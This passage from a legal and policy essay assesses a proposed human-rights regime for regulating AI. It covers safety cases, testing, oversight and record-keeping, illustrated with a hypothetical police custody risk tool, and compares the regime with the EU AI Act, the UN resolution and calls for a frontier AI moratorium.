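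However, nobody can sue a company merely for ignoring the Guiding Principles, so on their own they offer little more than a good voluntary code. The objection is weaker against Yeung and colleagues' proposal, because the statute they want would make the treaties' standard legally enforceable against companies.

Su's warning about co-optation applies even with such a statute. People who monitor human rights often rely on indicators, and they can mistake a good score for compliance. Suppose a bank must report the difference between its approval rates for men and women. Its staff may adjust the credit model until the difference disappears, and stop asking whether the model should use people's shopping habits at all. Su argues that companies then become "self-regulating subjects", which would bring back the problem human rights law was supposed to solve. She also reports a concern that easily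 measured rights will crowd out the rest. A regulator who can investigate how companies produced their figures would reduce this danger, but would need time and expertise.

The Human Rights Council returned to the subject on 6 October 2026, when it adopted Resolution 63/15 without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, the international lawyer Yuval Shany describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted solely to AI's effects on human rights. Its preamble covers AI's benefits, for example in health and education, and its risks to rights such as privacy, non-discrimination and free expression. The Council affirmed that international law applies to AI from design to use. It called on states to consider human rights when writing their own AI rules and to take appropriate measures against harm, with allowance for national circumstances.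 It also called for human rights due diligence and impact assessments.

The Council's resolutions are not legally binding, so this one does not require any government to pass a statute or set up a regulator, or any company to test a product. Shany welcomed the resolution but thought it fell short in several ways. In ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), civil society groups praised its recognition of economic and social rights and of environmental harm, but regretted that it did not deal adequately with AI surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association. Courts had already ruled on these subjects in *Bridges* and *Glukhin*. The resolution is therefore better evidence that states recognise human rights as a standard for AI than that they will enforce that standard.

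### Catastrophic risk and the right to life

Most of the harms that Yeung and colleagues discuss fall on people who could in principle go to court. By autumn 2026, human rights advocates were also worried about harms so severe that few people might survive to bring a case. In September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and on independent verification of its safety, as reported in Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). A week later he warned of "greater existential risks to every aspect of our lives" in an open letter quoted in Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026).

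European human rights law offers some basis for a duty to prevent such disasters. In 1993 a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people in the slum beside it, two years after experts had warned the authorities of the danger. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life. The court said states must regulate dangerous activities in advance, whether public or private, including their licensing, operation and supervision. If training a very powerful AI model is a dangerous activity, the same reasoning would require a state to license and supervise it.

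A claimant would still have to show that the danger was real and that the authorities knew or should have known about it. Experts had inspected the rubbish tip, but AI experts disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. The closest precedent is probably *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024), in which the court found that Switzerland had done too little about climate change. The judges allowed an association to bring the case but rejected the complaints of its individual members, who had not shown that they were affected seriously enough. They also relied on a scientific consensus about climate change, and there is no such consensus about AI risk. They decided the case under the right to private and family life, not the right to life. On the same day the court refused to let young people in Portugal sue other European countries over their emissions. People in Europe would therefore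 find it hard to use the Convention against a European state for failing to regulate a laboratory outside their own country, and they could not use it against the United States at all.

In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023), Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky proposed a different use of human rights. They want negative rights, which require others to refrain from acts such as killing or enslaving a person, to serve both as the basis for international regulation and as technical constraints on future AI systems. A system can usually respect every negative right at once by doing nothing, while duties to help people can easily conflict. But doing nothing is not safe for a system that already runs a power grid or a patient's ventilator. Engineers would also have to decide how indirect a contribution to a death the system must avoid, a question on which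 lawyers still disagree.

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts demanded that governments halt the development and sale of "frontier AI" (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). They defined this as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. According to the statement in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), the halt would last until governments had met five conditions, including independent assessment of models against international safety and human rights standards, and a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control.

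A moratorium would restrict rights, such as the freedom to conduct a business in the EU's Charter, so the proportionality test would apply to it. It would pursue a legitimate aim, the protection of life. The groups' definition of frontier AI is too loose for the legality step, because a company could not tell which of its models the definition covered, but a statute could set a clearer threshold. Companies would argue that a moratorium fails the necessity step because licensing and testing would be less restrictive and sufficient. The groups could reply that few regulators yet have the access or expertise to do the testing, so they want a halt until more do.

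The balance would depend on how likely a catastrophe is. The EU's precautionary principle allows legislators to restrict a product before scientists have settled how dangerous it is, but seldom obliges them to. A European government that believed the groups' warning would have a respectable legal case for a moratorium, though the European Court of Human Rights would probably not rule against a government for ignoring it.

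## Design, testing, oversight and records: how the proposed regime works

Police in Durham, England, used an algorithm called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help decide what to do with people they had arrested. It rated each suspect's risk of reoffending within two years as low, moderate or high. Yeung and colleagues mention HART only briefly, but a similar tool can illustrate how their proposed regime would work. Suppose a company is developing one for a police force in an EU country, and officers will be more likely to hold suspects it rates as high risk.

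The regime has four principles: design and deliberation; assessment, testing and evaluation; independent oversight, investigation and sanction; and traceability, evidence and proof. The EU's AI Act has a partial counterpart to each, though its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Act bans tools that predict crime solely by profiling people or assessing their personality, and treats most other police tools that predict reoffending as high-risk.

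### Design and deliberation

The company must design the tool from the outset to comply with human rights. The tool poses a high risk because a wrong rating could deprive a suspect of her liberty, so the company must also discuss its plans with the people the tool would affect. They might include people who have been arrested before, defence lawyers and residents of heavily policed districts. If the company planned to use suspects' postcodes, as HART did, residents could object that arrest records partly reflect where the police patrol. The company would then have to reconsider. The duty to redesign covers the business model as well as the software, so the company could drop the postcodes or sell the tool only for choosing whom to offer a rehabilitation programme.

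Yeung and colleagues want the new design to accommodate people's concerns, but they give nobody a veto and do not say who would choose the participants. A company could hold one meeting and change little, unless the regulator objected.

Experience with data protection suggests that a loosely worded duty to consult achieves little. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes organisations assess risky uses of personal data and seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 privacy professionals from 17 countries, mostly European. Eleven said they rarely or never involved the people whose data they were assessing, and five said they did. Some blamed cost or confidentiality, and one said clients saw no reason to involve them.

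The nearest counterpart in the AI Act is the duty to run a risk management system. The company must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until what remains is "acceptable". But it need not consult anyone who would bear those risks, and it decides for itself what is acceptable. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act* (2025), point out that the people at risk may judge this very differently. The duty also covers only risks that the company can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, a limit they find ambiguous. A company might read it as permission to ignore other risks, although the Act's stated purpose suggests that the company should keep a system with such risks off the market.

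### Assessment, testing and evaluation

The company must test the tool at every stage, from the first proposal to everyday use, and must periodically check its training data. It might run the tool on old cases to see how many people who did not reoffend would have been rated high risk, and whether those errors fell mainly on one ethnic group. If the tests reveal a significant threat to rights, the company must change the design. If no change makes the threat proportionate, it must abandon the tool in that form.

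Testing continues after the police start using the tool. The company must review it periodically and file the results with a public authority. It must also record harmful incidents, including complaints from the public, reassess the tool after such incidents, and publicly register any changes. Yeung and colleagues call this "AI vigilance", and it resembles the way drug companies track side effects. It could catch a change of use, which matters because tests for one purpose may reveal little about how a tool performs for another. For example, American courts and prosecutors have used COMPAS, a risk-scoring program, for decisions before trial, although its developers built it for decisions after trial.

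To decide how much risk is tolerable, Yeung and colleagues adapt a rule from safety engineering. British law requires operators of dangerous sites to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable". An oil company, for example, may refuse to install a further safeguard only if the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the danger it removes. Yeung and colleagues would replace this rule with the proportionality test. If the police used a system to score suspects, a safety engineer would ask whether better training data was worth the price. A human rights lawyer would first ask whether the law allowed the scoring, what legitimate aim it served, and whether something less intrusive, such as a checklist, would work as well.

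The replacement does not fully suit a custody tool, because liberty is not a qualified right. A regulator could not approve unlawful detentions, however useful the tool was overall. Yeung and colleagues write about reducing the risk of violations to an "acceptable level", which makes more sense for privacy than for liberty.

Under the AI Act, the company must test the tool before selling it and monitor it afterwards. The police force must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but Article 27 does not require it to give up the tool if the assessment is unfavourable. The Act also provides for an automated tool to help organisations complete the assessment "in a simplified manner", which Smuha and Yeung expect to encourage box-ticking.

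### Independent oversight and the safety case

The company must prove its compliance to a public regulator, which would need enough money and expertise to judge the proof. Yeung and colleagues take as their model the safety case, which Britain required of offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. They take five features of a good safety case regime from Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents:

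1. **A plan for every major hazard.** The operator identifies the hazards, chooses controls and explains how it will keep them working. For the custody tool, the hazards would include biased arrest records and officers who trust the rating too much.
2. **A case that the regulator can reject.** The operator must defend its methods, reasoning and evidence. A regulator who finds the company's tests for racial bias too weak can demand better ones.
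3. **A competent and independent regulator.** Inspectors check that the controls work in practice, as well as on paper. They might visit police stations to find out how often officers overrule the tool.
4. **Participation by employees.** Staff help to prepare the case, and inspectors consult them on visits. Custody officers may know, for instance, that nobody has time to question a rating at night.
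5. **A general duty of care.** The operator must do whatever is reasonably practicable to find and control hazards. A company that fills in every form but misses an obvious hazard has still broken the law.

The general duty is vague, but Hopkins thinks courts have made it fairly clear over many cases. AI developers would have no such decisions to consult at first. For the most sensitive systems, such as facial recognition used by governments in public places, Yeung and colleagues would also let the regulator require a licence in advance. A custody tool seems an obvious candidate for this requirement.

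Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises safety cases because people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This confirmation bias can make them overlook hazards that nobody has yet recognised. She prefers methods for finding ways a system could fail, and cites the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarines, which prescribes how to do the work. Yeung and colleagues report her criticism in a footnote without answering it. The regulator could partly counter this bias by paying a second team to argue that the custody tool violates rights.

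Confirmation bias is more dangerous when nobody outside the company can reject the safety case. Hopkins, whom Smuha and Yeung quote, warned that without independent scrutiny "a safety case may not be worth the paper it is written on". In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and would require a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. This may well improve its decisions, but OpenAI imposed the procedure on itself, and no public regulator has to accept the case before a release.

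The AI Act's counterpart to the regulator is the market surveillance authority, which for police tools is usually the data protection authority. It can demand documents and data and order a company to withdraw a system, but it normally acts only when it has reason to suspect a problem. For systems on the Annex III list of sensitive uses, apart from some biometric ones, companies may assess and declare their own compliance and then start selling. Our custody tool could therefore reach police stations before any official had examined it.

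Smuha and Yeung cite two examples from other products to explain this concern. Derek Larson and Sara Jordan compared toy recalls over two years and found them 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers may certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. This is suggestive at best, since a regulator that looks harder also finds more to recall. The other example shows that outside review can also fail if the reviewers look only at paperwork. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German certification body had approved the company's quality management system, but the rules did not require that body to inspect the implants.

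Britain, where HART was in use, is outside the AI Act. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators deal with some of AI's harms but no single body coordinates them, so some victims get no redress. It also found that developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee drew on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, but Karen Yeung was its special adviser, so its conclusions are not independent support for her proposal.

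### Traceability, evidence and proof

If a suspect complained a year later that the police had held her because of a wrong rating, an investigator would need to know which version of the tool produced the rating, what data it used and whether the officer considered anything else. Yeung and colleagues would therefore require the company to document its main design decisions and tests, and to build a tool that automatically logs its operation. They want enough evidence to hold people responsible, but do not expect anyone to understand every calculation. Since the company must prove its compliance, it would fail in its duty if it had no records.

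Yeung and colleagues would let some of this evidence stay confidential, because people who know how an algorithm works may be able to game it. But in high-risk cases they want regulators to have a legal right to inspect the algorithm and its data. Durham Police did not publish HART, but reportedly said they would show it to an algorithmic regulator. Companies that supply algorithms to American courts have instead claimed them as trade secrets.

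The AI Act comes closest to the proposal on record-keeping. It requires technical documentation and automatic logs, which the authorities can obtain. A suspect has no right under the Act to see the logs or test results. She can usually ask the police to explain an AI tool's role in their decision, though national or EU law may make exceptions. The public database of high-risk systems also contains less information about police tools than about most others.

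### Yeung's verdict on the Act

Smuha and Yeung conclude that the Act offers little more than "motherhood and apple pie", meaning principles that nobody opposes. They approve of its aims and of binding rules, but expect the principles to remain "primarily aspirational". They classify the Act as meta-regulation, the approach Yeung had recommended in 2019, but object that the EU adopted internal risk management by companies without requiring them to convince a regulator before a system goes on sale.

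Smuha and Yeung are also wary of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard will be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Engineers from large companies tend to dominate the committees that write these standards, and few of them know human rights law. Smuha and Yeung doubt that anyone could turn fundamental rights into general standards with precise measurements, because whether an interference is justified depends so much on the circumstances.

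Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) are more hopeful. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, they argue that regulators can measure risks to rights if they consider the severity of a harm first. For example, a hypothetical custody tool might have a 1% chance of causing a wrongful detention, with a severity of 10, and a 50% chance of causing a short delay, with a severity of 1. Multiplying probability by severity gives 0.1 for the detention and 0.5 for the delay, so the delay looks five times worse. A method that put severity first would deal with the detention before the delay. Gasiola and colleagues note that the European Commission has not presented a method for calculating risk, and warn of "risk hacking" if companies can choose their own method. That danger strengthens the case for an outside check.

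### Rights assessments in practice

A company can prove its case only if it knows which rights to consider. For *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights conducted 38 interviews about asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits with developers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. None of the developers or users assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and legal or business risks, and some also checked for bias. Nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence or the right to a defence, though these are among the first rights a lawyer would raise about a custody tool.

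Many interviewees relied on human oversight to prevent harm, although people often defer to a computer's output. In its press release, FRA called current methods of reducing the risks fragmented and unproven.

Only five of the 26 privacy professionals Wairimu and colleagues studied had carried out a rights assessment. Sixteen had not or did not know of them, and the other five did not say. Three professionals raised the lack of guidance and methods. One of these three said that "there is no accepted methodology", although they had used a method developed for the Dutch government.

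Both studies used small, unrepresentative samples. The interviews also ended in early 2025, long before any of the high-risk duties applied, so they do not show that companies will ignore those duties. They do suggest that many companies would write poor cases at first, and that regulators would need enough expertise to notice. FRA has found that some data protection authorities lack the resources for their existing work.

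### Can engineers build rights into software?

Yeung and colleagues assume that it is possible in theory to translate human rights into software requirements. They expect most success with privacy, non-discrimination and some rights to due process, such as the right to contest a decision. They concede that freedom of expression, conscience and association will be "fiendishly difficult" to translate.

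Even non-discrimination is harder than it looks. Suppose the company tests its tool on two groups of 1,000 suspects, and 500 reoffend in group A and 200 in group B. In each group, the tool rates 80% of the reoffenders as high risk, and 80% of the people it rates as high risk reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders rated as high risk | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Others rated as high risk | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

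A high rating is equally reliable for both groups, but a member of group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get one. No imperfect tool can equalise all these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates, so better programming would not remove the conflict. Somebody has to decide which inequality is worse. Human rights law can require the company and the police to justify their choice, but it does not provide a formula for making it.

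Engineers also cannot prove that such a tool is free of errors. In aviation, they use formal verification, which applies logic to show that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Yeung and colleagues thought this was impossible for machine-learned systems with the methods of 2019, because such programs are too complex and may change during use. Their claim was slightly too strong, since researchers had already proved particular properties of small neural networks. But even a perfect method would need a precise specification, and nobody has written one for a right such as the presumption of innocence.

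The preprint also states that "AI is not used in safety critical systems" because nobody can verify AI. This is no longer true. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless taxis give more than half a million rides a week in American cities. The evidence for their safety is statistical. Waymo calculated that over more than 270 million miles, its taxis were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

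The regime could accept evidence of this kind, so it does not depend on formal verification. But wrongful detentions are harder to count than crashes. When the police hold a suspect because of a high rating, nobody can observe what she would have done if released.

### Would the regime stifle innovation?

Yeung and colleagues answer the objection that regulation stifles innovation by arguing that it can encourage useful innovation. Limits on emissions, for example, helped to create a market for technology that reduces them. They also mention American calls for a law like the GDPR, but these show that people want data protection, not that it leaves innovation unharmed. Later evidence suggests that the GDPR did harm innovation. In 2022 the economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues estimated that it drove out about a third of the apps in Google's store and halved the number of new ones.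 Some of those apps may have been worth losing.

However, several people told FRA that the AI Act would help developers build better systems and compete on equal terms, though their opinions are weaker evidence than market data.

Yeung and colleagues would ask much less of low-risk systems, so a start-up with a photo-editing app should have little to prove. Start-ups selling custody tools would face heavy costs for consultation, testing and records, and some would give up. But the police should not use a custody tool if the company selling it cannot afford to find out whether it leads to the wrong people being locked up.
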